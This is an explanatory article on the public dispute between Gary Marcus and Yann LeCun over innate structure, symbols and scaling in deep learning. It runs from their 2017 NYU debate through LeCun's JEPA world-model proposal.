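# The Marcus–LeCun Dispute over the Limits of Deep Learning, 2017–2026

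## What did Marcus and LeCun disagree about in 2017?

Since October 2017, Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun have argued publicly about how much a neural network can learn from data and how much its designers must build in beforehand. Marcus is a cognitive scientist, now professor emeritus at New York University (NYU), who has studied how infants learn abstract rules. He criticises the artificial intelligence (AI) industry but has also worked in it. He founded Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016, and then launched Uber's AI laboratory, as Joyner reported in *NYU's Gary Marcus is an Artificial Intelligence Contrarian* (2017). LeCun is a computer scientist at NYU who in 2017 also worked at Facebook's AI research group. He developed the convolutional network, a design for recognising images, which banks were using to read digits by about 1995. He, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won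 the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, as LeCun and Manyika recount in *Learning Abstractions* (2026).

### Deep learning, symbols and innateness

Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks by adjusting their connection weights step by step to reduce error. LeCun defined it as "gradient-based learning of non-linear functions" in a 2018 tweet that appears in The Next Web's *World renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter* (2018). The input, such as a photograph, enters the network as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The last layer's output is the network's answer. A training program measures the error E of that answer and uses the chain rule of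 calculus to work out how E would change if each weight w rose slightly. It then replaces each w with w − η·∂E/∂w, where η is a small step size, and moves on to more examples.

In supervised learning, a system learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. *The Power and Limits of Deep Learning and AI* (Vodrahalli, 2017), a set of lecture notes, records LeCun telling an audience six weeks after the debate that this described about 95% of machine learning's applications. He expected that the next revolution would not come from supervised learning. Self-supervised learning, which in 2017 he mostly called unsupervised or predictive learning, needs no human labels because the system predicts hidden or later parts of the data from the rest. For example, it might predict the next second of a video from the first, and the video itself supplies the correct answer. LeCun thought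 that animals and people learn mainly in this way, and much of his case against built-in machinery depends on that claim.

Symbol manipulation means using rules to compute with explicit symbols and variables, as algebra, logic and ordinary programs do. The rule "double x" works for every number, including numbers nobody has tried. In Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus says he has spent much of his career arguing for hybrid systems, which combine such rules with neural networks rather than replacing the networks.

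Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, uses "innate" for whatever a creature or machine acquires independently of learning, and notes that the literature contains more than two dozen other uses. Innate machinery in this sense covers the algorithms, forms of representation and knowledge that a system has before any experience. It can include machinery for learning, such as the inborn device for acquiring language that Noam Chomsky proposed children have. Evidence that children learn their language from their parents therefore does not count against Chomsky's proposal.

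### The debate of 5 October 2017

NYU's Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness held the debate, and the philosopher David Chalmers moderated it. The organisers' announcement, *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, placed the two men in an older dispute in cognitive science. Nativists think that people are born with many specialised, or domain-specific, mental mechanisms, each suited to a particular kind of problem. Empiricists think that all-purpose learning does most of the work. According to the organisers, LeCun expected general learning mechanisms to play the most important role in advanced AI, while Marcus expected deep learning to remain limited without much more domain-specific machinery.

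The 2017 debate was friendly. Marcus later recalled in *Some things @GaryMarcus might say* that he opened with a list of points he and LeCun agreed on, which LeCun had approved by email that day. Relations soured in January 2018, after Marcus published ten concerns about deep learning.

At the debate he offered a different list of ten, the candidates for innate machinery that he thought AI would need. He drew it partly from his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* and partly from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's work on what infants grasp early in life:

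1. representations of objects;
2. structured, algebraic representations, whose parts combine into wholes as terms combine into an equation;
3. operations over variables, like the doubling rule above;
4. a distinction between types and tokens (dogs in general as against my dog);
5. a capacity to represent sets, locations, paths, trajectories, obstacles and enduring individuals;
6. a way of representing the affordances of objects, meaning what one can do with them;
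7. spatiotemporal contiguity, the principle that things do not jump from one place or moment to another;
8. causality;
9. translational invariance, the principle that a thing stays the same thing when it changes position;
10. a capacity for cost-benefit analysis.

In a paper published three months later, Marcus reported that when Chalmers pressed LeCun on the list, LeCun answered that none of the ten items needed to be innate and suggested no others. Marcus summarized the answer briefly without quoting it, and LeCun qualified this view in his own statements that winter in a way that Marcus did not record.

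LeCun wanted machines to have concepts such as causality and objects, but he thought they could learn them by prediction and did not need them built in. He told Manyika that he had worked for years on predicting video, in the hope that a system trained that way would come to understand that the world is three-dimensional and that objects move independently. For example, a network might learn about objects from video of a cup sliding behind a box and coming out on the other side. Keeping some record of the hidden cup improves the network's predictions of the later frames, so training favours keeping one.

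Marcus doubted that learning could start from so little. He cited Spelke's point that it is hard to see how abstractions such as objects, sets and places could arise from association alone, and he collected evidence of very early abilities. Newborn infants can tell speech from closely matched artificial sounds, and in one 2017 experiment late-term fetuses told upright faces from upside-down ones. This evidence makes a strong case about people but a weaker one about machines, which can draw on far more data than any infant and don't need early abilities to survive. Marcus himself called the question of machines an open empirical one.

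There was also some engineering evidence from two systems with a built-in concept of objects, which Matthew Hutson described in a *Science* article excerpted in *A.I. needs to learn like a human child* (Bownds, 2018). DeepMind's interaction networks have a built-in assumption that the world consists of separate objects that act on one another, and they predicted the motion of falling strings and bouncing balls far more accurately than a generic neural network. The robotics company Vicarious tested its "schema networks", which are also designed to infer causes, on the video game Breakout. When the researchers moved the bricks or put three balls into play, the schema network kept playing well without further training, while a leading conventional network failed. These results support Marcus's position on speed of learning and coping with change, but they do not refute LeCun's, because a built-in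 assumption can be useful without being necessary. Settling whether such assumptions are necessary would have required building a general learner that acquired the ten items from data, or showing that no such learner could exist, and in 2017 nobody had done either.

### Marcus's formula for cognition

Marcus tried to make the disagreement more exact by writing cognition as a function of four variables:

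cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, such as a rule for adjusting weights or a procedure for searching through moves. The letter r stands for innate representational formats, such as a grid of pixels, a tree, or a slot that can hold any value. The letter k stands for innate knowledge, such as the rules of chess or the fact that objects persist when out of sight. The letter e stands for experience, which for a machine means its training data and whatever happens to it afterwards.

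A true blank slate would have k and r at zero and a at some minimal value, perhaps a single operation that changes weights in response to reward. Everything else would come from e. Marcus placed LeCun close to this position, alongside John Locke, who had compared the mind to white paper.

The formula classifies a system's components but cannot be used for calculation. Marcus gave no units for the variables, and some components do not fit a single category; he counted tree search under both a and r. "Approaching zero" therefore describes only a direction, and no system can reach zero. Under the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, no learning algorithm is best for every problem. Any learner must generalize beyond its examples in some particular way, which commits it to some assumptions, so a cannot be zero. Marcus credited a 1992 paper by Stuart Geman and colleagues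 with showing the same for r. Even an ordinary neural network begins with its designer's choices about the number of layers, the meaning of the inputs and the learning rule.

The remaining dispute was about how much innate structure a learning system needs, and what kind. *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* also uses *No Free Lunch* reasoning to argue that the more an algorithm assumes, the more easily it learns but the fewer problems it can handle. LeCun wanted to preserve generality, while Marcus worried about systems having to relearn from scratch what a billion years of evolution had already worked out. Some empiricists answer that evolution is itself a kind of learning. Marcus thought this one of the weakest replies he had heard, because it stretches "learning" to cover everything that either side believes in, and because an individual animal or machine would still have the products of that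 process before its own experience starts.

### Convolution as the test case

Ninth on Marcus's list is translational invariance, and LeCun had built his reputation on a machine with that very principle inside it. A convolutional network, or ConvNet, applies one small grid of weights, a filter, at every position in an image. If x is the image and w is a filter of 5 by 5 weights, the output at position (i, j) is

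y(i, j) = Σ w(u, v) · x(i + u, j + v)

where the sum runs over the 25 cells (u, v) of the filter. The weights do not depend on i or j. If a shape moves three pixels to the right, the filter's response also moves three pixels to the right and, away from the edges of the image, stays otherwise the same. Later layers can combine the responses across a region and so recognise the shape wherever it lies.

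A layer that connects each of the 784 pixels in a 28 by 28 image to each of 784 outputs by a separate weight has 614,656 weights, all of which must be learned from the training data. Such a layer could learn to recognise a 7 in the top left corner and still have to learn it again at the bottom right. The designer of a convolutional filter decides before training that it will use the same 25 weights across the whole image, so what it learns in one corner also applies in the other.

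Marcus quoted LeCun's own 1989 paper to support his case for built-in knowledge. In it, LeCun had assumed that good performance on new real-world cases requires "some a priori knowledge about the task", and had concluded that generalisation improves "as the amount of built-in knowledge goes up". Marcus thought LeCun had invented the most successful piece of innate machinery in deep learning and then turned against the reason for its success.

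LeCun in effect replied on 2 February 2018, in a discussion at Stanford with Christopher Manning, who works on language and deep learning. According to the moderator's account (See, 2018), LeCun called structure a "necessary evil". He considered it necessary because the networks of the time trained poorly without it, and an evil because every assumption is wrong for some of the data and may soon be out of date. He suggested that ConvNets themselves might be obsolete in ten years. He claimed that a similar network without built-in convolution would work just as well but take longer to train. His example was the brain, which he said has no innate convolution yet learns the same low-level features as a ConvNet, such as detectors for edges at a given angle, because it is good at learning without labels.

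Marcus's report omits this qualification, which removes most of the apparent contradiction with LeCun's position in 1989. Someone can believe both that built-in knowledge helps a network with limited data and weak training methods, and that better methods will make it unnecessary. But the second belief was a forecast, and in early 2018 LeCun could not point to a general learner that had made convolution redundant.

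His example from the brain can also be challenged. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning algorithms of any kind, and that the highly structured wiring of a newborn brain enables it to learn so fast. A brain may therefore lack convolution in the engineer's sense and still have a lot of innate structure.

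Manning called structure a "necessary good" because it lets a system learn more from less data and at a higher level of abstraction. He conceded that designers often get it wrong. For example, networks designed around the way phrases nest inside other phrases had produced mixed results. See thought the difference between the two speakers was subtle, perhaps a chicken-and-egg problem. Manning saw structure as the key to learning without labels, while LeCun saw learning without labels as the only lasting way to obtain structure. Manning and LeCun agreed that reward should ideally be innate, so that a system treats understanding the world correctly as its own reward. An innate reward belongs somewhere in *a* in Marcus's notation, so even LeCun's ideal machine had something built in.

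### What AlphaZero showed

Marcus thought the best evidence for small values of a, r and k came from a series of game programs by the London laboratory DeepMind. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without records of human games, and defeated the earlier versions of AlphaGo that had learned from such records. In December 2017, AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. DeepMind titled its paper on AlphaGo Zero *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* and wrote that the program started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate.

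Programs of this kind combine a neural network with a search. As LeCun explained to Manyika, the network scores the possible moves, and the search explores only the most promising ones, then the replies to those, and so on down a branching tree. The search drops branches based on evaluations of their positions. At the end of a game, reinforcement learning uses the result to correct the estimates for earlier moves.

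Marcus went through the design and asked where each part had come from:

| Component | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search, which samples lines of play and keeps statistics on them | DeepMind's programmers |
| Rules of the game | DeepMind's programmers |
| Representation of the board | DeepMind's programmers |
| Convolutional layers | DeepMind's programmers |
| Use of the Go board's rotations and reflections (AlphaGo Zero) | DeepMind's programmers |
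| Judgement of which moves and positions are good | Learned from self-play |

Marcus was right on the narrow point that a, r and k were all well above zero. DeepMind had already acknowledged the rules, claiming "no knowledge of the domain beyond basic rules" in its paper. The two sides were partly talking about different things. DeepMind meant that the program had received no human games or advice on strategy, which concerns e, while Marcus was looking at the other three variables. The last row of the table also matters, because it contains nearly everything a human player would call skill at Go, and the program acquired it in days.

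Marcus went further and argued that the built-in parts were responsible for the Go programs' success. He compared the programs with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which had no rules, no tree search, no game-specific data tricks and no representation of the game beyond the screen, the score and the joystick moves. He assumed that this simpler system could not have reached the top level at Go, and suspected, without offering evidence, that DeepMind had tried it and not reported the failure. His conclusion about the built-in parts is plausible, but a proper test would remove one component at a time from the same program and measure how much worse it played.

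The relevance of any of this to general intelligence is much less clear. Go, chess and shogi are two-player, zero-sum games with no hidden information or chance. Marcus pointed out that a leading poker program had needed different innate structures, and that AlphaZero might have to be retrained from scratch for a different board size. He therefore expected language, vision and social life each to have their own requirements. But most of the machinery DeepMind built in is not on his list of ten. The list omits tree search, and he thought that people probably learn to look ahead in games by combining their understanding of time, causality and the intentions of others. AlphaZero therefore supports the claim that *something* must be built in, which the No Free Lunch theorem had already established, but apart from another success for convolution, it gives little help in choosing what. Marcus admitted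 that his positive argument was the weaker one. To his knowledge, nobody had searched systematically for the kinds of innate knowledge that help across many different problems.

LeCun did not treat the game programs as proof of his own view either. In a November 2017 lecture, a few weeks after the AlphaGo Zero paper, he called the achievement incredible as engineering but said it was unclear whether it applied to AI more broadly. His reason, as Vodrahalli records it, was that a computer can simulate a board game and play more rounds than humanity ever has, whereas a machine in the physical world cannot run faster than real time and may not survive its mistakes. LeCun said such a machine would need a model of the world, learned by observation, in which it could test actions before taking them.

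## What did Marcus say deep learning could not do, and how did LeCun answer?

On 2 January 2018, three months after the debate, Marcus published *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), shifting his focus from the machinery he thought AI needed to the failures he expected without it. The paper raised ten concerns and concluded that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" before AI could reach artificial general intelligence, by which he meant human-like flexibility in solving unfamiliar problems. He wanted researchers to keep using deep learning, which he compared to a power screwdriver, a good tool in a workshop that also needs hammers and pliers.

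### The ten concerns

Four of the concerns deal with inputs that differ from the training examples. Marcus argued that deep learning needs too much data, transfers poorly to altered tasks, assumes a stable world and gives answers that users cannot fully trust. People, by contrast, can learn an abstraction from a single sentence. Anyone told that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 and under 21 knows at once whether they have one. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested for this kind of weakness in sixteen systems that answer questions about a passage of text. When they added distracting sentences, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

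Another four concern how a network represents knowledge. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no natural way to represent hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside a clause, and that it struggled with inferences that a text leaves unstated. A system that cannot represent the difference between "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" cannot work out who is leaving whom. He also wrote that prior knowledge, such as Newton's laws, was hard to build into a network, and that networks had no inherent way to tell causes from correlations. For example, children's height and vocabulary increase together, but learning words does not make a child taller.

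The last two concerns are about engineering. Programmers cannot read a network's millions of weights the way they read named variables in ordinary code, and they cannot guarantee that a network that works in one setting will work in another.

Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far", so the paper mostly describes the technology of 2017 and makes few claims about what is impossible. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, a December 2018 essay for Nautilus, Marcus accepted that nobody had formally proved any limits on deep learning, and he thought the evidence for them was strong but only suggestive. He did have one argument that went beyond current failures, and he traced several of the ten concerns to it.

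### The even-number experiment

In 1997 Marcus trained small neural networks to copy a number. The input units represented the number in binary, so that 6 was 0110, and the correct output was the same four digits. A layer of hidden units lay between input and output. He trained the networks on even numbers only and then tested them on all numbers. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) he gave typical results, among them these:

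| Test input | Correct copy | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0110 (6) | 0110 | 0110 |
| 1110 (14) | 1110 | 1110 |
| 0011 (3) | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1001 (9) | 1001 | 1000 |
| 1111 (15) | 1111 | 1110 |

The network copied even numbers that were not in its training data, but it turned 15 into 14. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the correct value for the last output unit was always 0 during training.

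This result follows from how training adjusts the weights. On every training example, the rule changes the last output unit's weights to bring its output closer to 0. The derivative of the error with respect to a weight leaving the last input unit contains that unit's value as a factor. That value is 0 for every even number, so the derivative is also 0 and the weight stays at its random starting value. Training therefore never teaches the network to carry a final 1 from input to output. Marcus found that extra hidden units and extra hidden layers made no difference. The last input and the last target are still 0 on every training example, however many layers lie between them.

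Marcus used the term "training space" for the region of possible inputs that the training examples cover. His networks could memorise examples and fill in the gaps between them, but could not extrapolate beyond that region. He contrasted them with seven-month-old infants in his laboratory, who heard about two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as *la ta ta* and then recognised the pattern in entirely new syllables.

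The network's answer is consistent with its training data, which fit "copy the number" and "copy the first three digits and write 0" equally well. People choose the first rule because they assume that every digit should be treated the same way, but a fully connected network does not have that assumption built in. The experiment is a simple example of the earlier point that every learner needs assumptions to generalise.

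Convolution supplies the missing assumption. A filter that uses the same weights at every digit could learn copying from examples in the first three positions and then copy the fourth correctly. Marcus agreed that convolution solves problems in which something keeps its identity as it changes position. But most abstractions have nothing to do with position. In 2017 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, on commands that combined familiar words in new ways. The networks did well when the test commands closely resembled the training commands but failed badly when they had to combine the parts systematically.

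Engineers can also widen the training space by adding odd numbers to the data. Marcus thought this less useful in language, where new combinations are endless. His argument is harder to apply to a large network, because nobody can easily say where its training space ends, whereas the boundary is obvious with four binary digits. Marcus also noted that success depends heavily on how a problem is set up and represented, so it is hard to predict from the 1997 result which new sentences a network trained on millions of web pages will get wrong.

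### LeCun's replies in 2018

Marcus has often quoted LeCun as calling the paper "mostly wrong". More detailed criticism came from Thomas Dietterich, a prominent machine-learning researcher whom LeCun called "exactly right". The Next Web's *That's not how any of this works* reproduces Dietterich's complaint of 4 January 2018 that Marcus had barely addressed deep learning's accomplishments. According to Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018), Dietterich also argued that deep networks learn representations as well as mappings from input to output. A translation network reads a sentence, represents it in memory and generates the translation from that representation. Dietterich said this worked better than anything symbolic AI had produced.

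Machine translation was a good reply to the suggestion that neural networks could not represent sentences usefully, but a weaker reply to the even-number argument, because a translation system can do well on average and still fail on sentences unlike those in its training data.

LeCun also suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning. Marcus had described deep learning mainly as a way of classifying patterns using labelled examples. But his paper had already discussed LeCun's proposal to train networks on unlabelled video. Marcus thought this useful but doubted it would solve the problems on his list. His own experiment supports his doubt but doesn't refute LeCun. Copying a number needs no human labels, because the input is itself the correct answer, and the network still failed. But LeCun's hope rested on the richness of video, and a string of four digits offers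 nothing comparable to learn.

LeCun's third reply was that Marcus had nothing practical to offer. Synced reported him as saying that the number of valuable recommendations Marcus had made was "exactly zero". The complaint came up again in November 2018, after Yoshua Bengio said in an interview that researchers needed to extend deep learning to reasoning and causality. Marcus tweeted about the interview, presenting it as a move towards his own position, and a long argument followed. According to Marcus's account in Nautilus, LeCun claimed that Marcus hated deep learning and had no right to criticise it because he did not develop algorithms. Marcus answered that his own company had used deep learning and that he had praised convolution at the NYU debate. He added that science needs critics, and that LeCun himself had rightly criticised deep reinforcement learning.

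In his tweets LeCun made a narrower point than the one Marcus attributed to him. He challenged Marcus to propose practical alternatives, then conceded that a critic need not have any. He objected to giving someone credit for solving a problem when they had not proposed a solution. LeCun was largely right at the time about the state of the alternatives. In February 2019 Marcus told Synced, in *AI Hasn't Found Its Isaac Newton*, that what he wanted did not yet exist in AI.

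A year later, *The Next Decade in AI* set out Marcus's fuller programme, which called for hybrid architectures, large stores of partly innate knowledge, methods of reasoning, and internal models of particular situations. Marcus pointed to working hybrids such as Google Search, which combined neural networks with a symbolic database of facts. He also cited a research system that learned concepts from images and answered questions about those images better than the purely neural systems its designers compared it with. These examples showed only that hybrids could work on particular tasks, and Marcus did not claim they showed that a hybrid could reach general intelligence.

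The November exchange also produced LeCun's clearest statement of his own view. On 24 November, Marcus promised to eat his "proverbial hat" if someone showed him a deep network that could invent mathematics and astronomy. Two days later, in a tweet that The Next Web reproduced, LeCun wrote that everyone could see something was missing from AI, that the interesting question was what, and that deep learning "will be part of the solution".

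Marcus had been saying since 2012 that deep learning would be one element among several, so on a literal reading the two men agreed, but they meant different things by "deep learning". LeCun's broad definition includes almost any architecture that gradients can train, even one with a memory or a reasoning module. Marcus was mostly criticising the networks then in use. A future system that learned to reason over variables by gradient descent would have been a success for deep learning by LeCun's definition and a vindication of hybrids by Marcus's.

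### Did language models have a model of the world?

By late 2019 the argument had moved to large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Marcus tested GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-2 had no built-in grammar or concepts of space, time or objects, so in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020) he treated it as a test of the blank-slate view that intelligence can be learned from experience without innate knowledge.

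GPT-2 wrote fluently but lost track of simple events. When Marcus gave it a prompt in which two trophies were on a table and another was added, it continued that there were five. For four plates with one cookie each, it gave a total of 24 cookies. Marcus reports that when he first posted such failures in October 2019, LeCun attributed them to a quirk of numbers, which nobody had specifically trained the network to handle. Marcus then tried prompts without numbers. In one, someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, and GPT-2 placed the clothes "at my mom's house". It scored about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark of such questions that he presented that December.

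Marcus argued that GPT-2 lacked cognitive models, by which he meant running records of the things in a situation, their properties and how they change. Someone who hears about an empty shelf, then two books placed on it, then one more, updates the record from zero to two to three. GPT-2 had learned to answer a question about where something is with a place, but Marcus argued that it had no record of where the laundry in his example was. According to Marcus's *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?* (2022), LeCun responded in 2019 by accusing him of fighting a rear-guard battle.

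The examples answered the remark about numbers well, because GPT-2 failed in the same way when no numbers were involved. They show that GPT-2 could not reliably keep track of a situation, but not that it had no model of the situation at all, since a partial or unstable model would also produce many wrong answers. Marcus considered a similar objection about game-playing networks, whose internal states sometimes correlate with facts about the game. He replied that a system has a weak claim to having such a model if it cannot transfer what it knows to new circumstances. That standard is reasonable, but it makes reliability part of what "model" means, so a system could come to meet it gradually.

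Marcus also wrote in 2020 that expecting cognitive models to emerge from ever larger collections of text was "like waiting for a miracle". The blogger Scott Alexander later objected, in *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling*, that newer versions of GPT had quickly fixed most of the flaws Marcus had listed. Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. A list of wrong answers could not settle the disagreement, because Alexander saw each correction as progress while Marcus attributed it to more data.

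### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

On 10 March 2022 Marcus put his case to a wider public in a Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued mainly against scaling, the strategy of improving networks by giving them more data, weights and computing power. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found that language models predicted text better as they grew, and that the improvement followed a regular curve.

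Marcus objected that the curve might measure the wrong thing, because better prediction of words is not the same as better comprehension. He also argued that the curve was an observed trend that could slow down at any time, like the steady improvement of computer chips. He cited work from DeepMind and Google in which larger models became more fluent without comparable gains in truthfulness, reasoning or common sense.

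Marcus wrote that the field "may already be running into scaling limits", which is more cautious than his title. He argued in the essay that scale alone would not give reliable reasoning and that AI would also need symbols. He did not claim that deep learning would stop improving at everything.

Marcus's most recent evidence was the NetHack Challenge of 2021, a competition to play an old computer game in which the player explores a newly generated dungeon each time. A purely symbolic system beat the best deep-learning entries by a factor of three. Marcus suspected that memorised patterns were little help in an unfamiliar dungeon, and that a player had to reason about objects and their relations. This fits his argument about the training space. But designers can also write their own knowledge of the game into a symbolic system, and the competition did not show how much of the win came from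 that knowledge rather than from the use of symbols.

Marcus also favored hybrids because people have already written down much of the world's knowledge in symbols, and he thought it wasteful to make machines relearn it from scratch. He pointed out that symbolic programs do arithmetic reliably, and that engineers can inspect them and sometimes prove that they work. These are strong reasons to give an AI system access to symbolic tools, but they don't settle whether the system's own thinking must be symbolic. LeCun took up that question a few months later.

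### Built in or learned?

In the summer of 2022, LeCun and Jacob Browning, a philosopher working with him at NYU, replied in Noema with *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*. The essay began with earlier predictions that neural networks would fail. Critics had said that networks could not learn non-linear functions, then that they were too hard to train, then that they needed too many labelled examples. Researchers had overcome each difficulty, the last through self-supervised models such as GPT-3. Browning and LeCun expected researchers to overcome the difficulty with symbolic reasoning too.

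They agreed that human-like AI would have to manipulate symbols, and they did not claim that existing systems did it well. When asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, the image generator DALL-E sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. But they rejected the idea that people had to design the symbols and rules and install them in advance. They saw symbols as a cultural invention that humans acquired through general learning abilities and used to coordinate with one another. A machine might likewise learn to use symbols from examples.

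Browning and LeCun also had a technical objection to a built-in symbolic module. A rule such as "if the symbol is P, do this; otherwise do that" gives the same result until the symbol changes, and then the result jumps. Small adjustments to the network feeding the rule usually don't affect the result, so training cannot determine which way to move the weights. They also feared that such a module would become a bottleneck for all reasoning. They did not want researchers to stop studying hybrids, but noted that work on them since the 1980s had produced no decisive success.

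In his Noema rejoinder, Marcus first complained that the two had misdescribed him. They had written that, in his view, a system that lacks symbol manipulation at the start will never have it. But in 2001 he had written that his experiments did not guarantee that the capacity was innate, and he now said that "of course" it might be learned. He also had not said that deep learning could make no further progress. He denied that symbols rule out differentiation in principle, and pointed out that researchers were exploring many ways to combine neural and symbolic systems besides placing one module on top of another.

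On these points Marcus had the better of the exchange. He was also right that Browning and LeCun had not dealt with his evidence from infants, who seem to extend abstract patterns long before they learn arithmetic or read maps. He called their argument from critics' past defeats a weak induction, since overcoming several obstacles does not guarantee overcoming the next. His example was Minerva, Google's new mathematical model, which still struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. His objection is sound, but it also applies to anyone who infers from the failures of 2022 that later networks would fail too.

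Marcus regarded the essay as a major concession. In 2015 LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had called for operations on large vectors to "replace rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions", and now LeCun was calling symbol manipulation necessary. Christopher Manning, who had joined LeCun in the 2018 Stanford discussion, also saw some evolution in LeCun's position. But the 2015 paper had also called for systems that combined learned representations with complex reasoning, so LeCun could have wanted machines to reason in both years while still expecting them to do it by operating on vectors.

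Much of the quarrel over the word "hybrid" comes from this difference. Marcus distinguished how a system arises from how it works, and concluded that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". If training produces a network that binds values to variables and applies the same operation to all of them, his conclusion follows, even if nobody built the mechanism in. Browning and LeCun, however, described the goal of deep learning as the right symbol-using *behaviour*, and did not require symbol manipulation inside the machine. A network might multiply correctly without using anything like a variable, in which case it would manipulate symbols in their sense but not in Marcus's. Neither side said what evidence inside a network would distinguish the two cases.

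The rest of the dispute was empirical. Marcus sorted systems into those that have symbol manipulation from the start, those that lack it but can learn it, and those that cannot fully acquire it even with adequate training. He put the deep networks of 2022 in the last group, with some caveats. Browning and LeCun thought the networks were already reasoning with symbols to some degree and would improve. Both sides accepted that a learner must have something built in and that more data and more layers would not be enough. LeCun's design for a future AI had six built-in modules, one of them a fixed measure of the system's discomfort. Marcus asked why LeCun accepted these but not built-in symbol manipulation. According to Marcus, LeCun's only response to the rejoinder was to retweet a reply by Browning that addressed none of Marcus's specific objections.

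## Why did LeCun turn against language models, and did that bring him closer to Marcus?

In June 2022, LeCun posted a position paper for comment, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which set out the six-module design that Marcus questioned. He wanted to build a machine that plans using a learned world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of the machine's own actions. An LLM was at most one possible component.

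Much of this was not new for LeCun, who had called for learned world models in his November 2017 lecture and had promoted self-supervised learning for years. But he had not foreseen, he says in LeCun and Manyika, that its great success would come from text rather than video. The success of LLMs did not persuade him that they were enough. In October 2020 he wrote on Facebook that trying to build intelligent machines by scaling up models like GPT-3 was like trying to reach the moon by building higher-flying aeroplanes.

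LeCun did change his mind about generative models of images and video, which try to predict every detail of what is missing or comes next. In a September 2022 interview with ZDNET, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he said he had favoured them until about two years earlier. He gave them up because researchers had applied the training methods of language models to images and the result was "a complete failure".

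His explanation was mathematical. A language model can give a probability to every word in the dictionary because the list is finite and fairly short. Even a grid of 10 by 10 black or white dots has 2^100 possible states, about 10^30, and a real video frame has vastly more. LeCun said nobody knew how to write down a proper probability distribution over all possible frames. Video generators such as Sora have since produced convincing frames without listing the probability of each one, so this difficulty does not rule out generation. LeCun also objected to wasting resources on irrelevant detail. A self-driving car has to predict what pedestrians and other cars will do, and he did not want its model to use resources on leaves moving in the wind or ripples on a pond.

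LeCun also thought that text left out too much. He and Browning wrote in their August 2022 essay, *AI and the limits of language*, that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". But LeCun still wanted large networks. He told ZDNET that scaling was necessary and that the models of the time "may be a component of a future intelligent system".

### How JEPA works

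LeCun's alternative was the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract representation of missing or future data instead of every detail. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a preview of the position paper, describes the method. For example, if x is a short piece of video and y is the piece that follows it, JEPA uses x to predict a representation of y.

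1. One encoder turns x into a list of numbers, s_x, and another turns y into s_y.
2. A predictor receives s_x and tries to work out s_y. It may also receive a latent variable z, which stands for whatever x cannot reveal, such as whether the car ahead will turn left or right.
3. The training program measures the distance between s_y and the prediction, Pred(s_x, z), and adjusts the weights of the encoders and the predictor to reduce it.

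The program never compares pixels, so if the position of each leaf is too hard to predict, the encoder can lower the error by omitting the leaves from s_y.

This freedom can lead to collapse, in which the encoder gives the same numbers for every video and prediction becomes perfect but useless. Contrastive methods prevent collapse by also training on pairs of x and y that do not belong together, but they need very many such pairs when the representations are long. LeCun preferred to add terms to the training error that keep the representations informative. One method from his group, VICReg, requires each number in the representation to vary by some minimum amount across examples and discourages correlations between the numbers. Designers must also limit the information in z, because otherwise z could carry the answer.

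LeCun openly acknowledged the weakness of this solution. If two numbers, plotted as a point, always fall on a spiral, the position along the spiral determines both, yet their correlation can be zero. VICReg would then count them as two pieces of information when there is only one. He told ZDNET that researchers could only approximate information content, and that JEPA might run into obstacles they could not overcome.

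### Planning and the built-in cost

A trained JEPA predicts but does not yet act. To plan, the system starts from its representation of the present, s_0, and imagines a sequence of actions a_0, a_1, a_2 and so on. The world model predicts each next state in turn:

s_(t+1) = Pred(s_t, a_t)

A cost module scores the predicted states, and the planner changes the imagined actions to lower the total cost. It can use the same gradient method as training, but it adjusts only the actions and keeps the weights fixed. The system carries out the first action, observes what happened and plans again. Engineers call this model-predictive control. LeCun traced the idea to the calculation of rocket trajectories around 1960 and did not claim it was new. In slides from July 2023, LeCun (2023) added "guardrail" costs that the system cannot alter and that apply to every predicted state.

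For longer tasks, he proposed stacking JEPAs. A high-level model of someone making crêpes might predict only that the cook will mix the ingredients and then fry the batter. Each step becomes a goal for a lower-level model, which computes the hand movements.

The cost module is partly innate. According to Meta AI, its "intrinsic cost" is "hard-wired and immutable" and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the machine. A second part, the critic, learns to predict future discomfort. LeCun compared this to a nine-month-old baby, whose pleasure in standing up is hard-wired but who has to learn how to stand.

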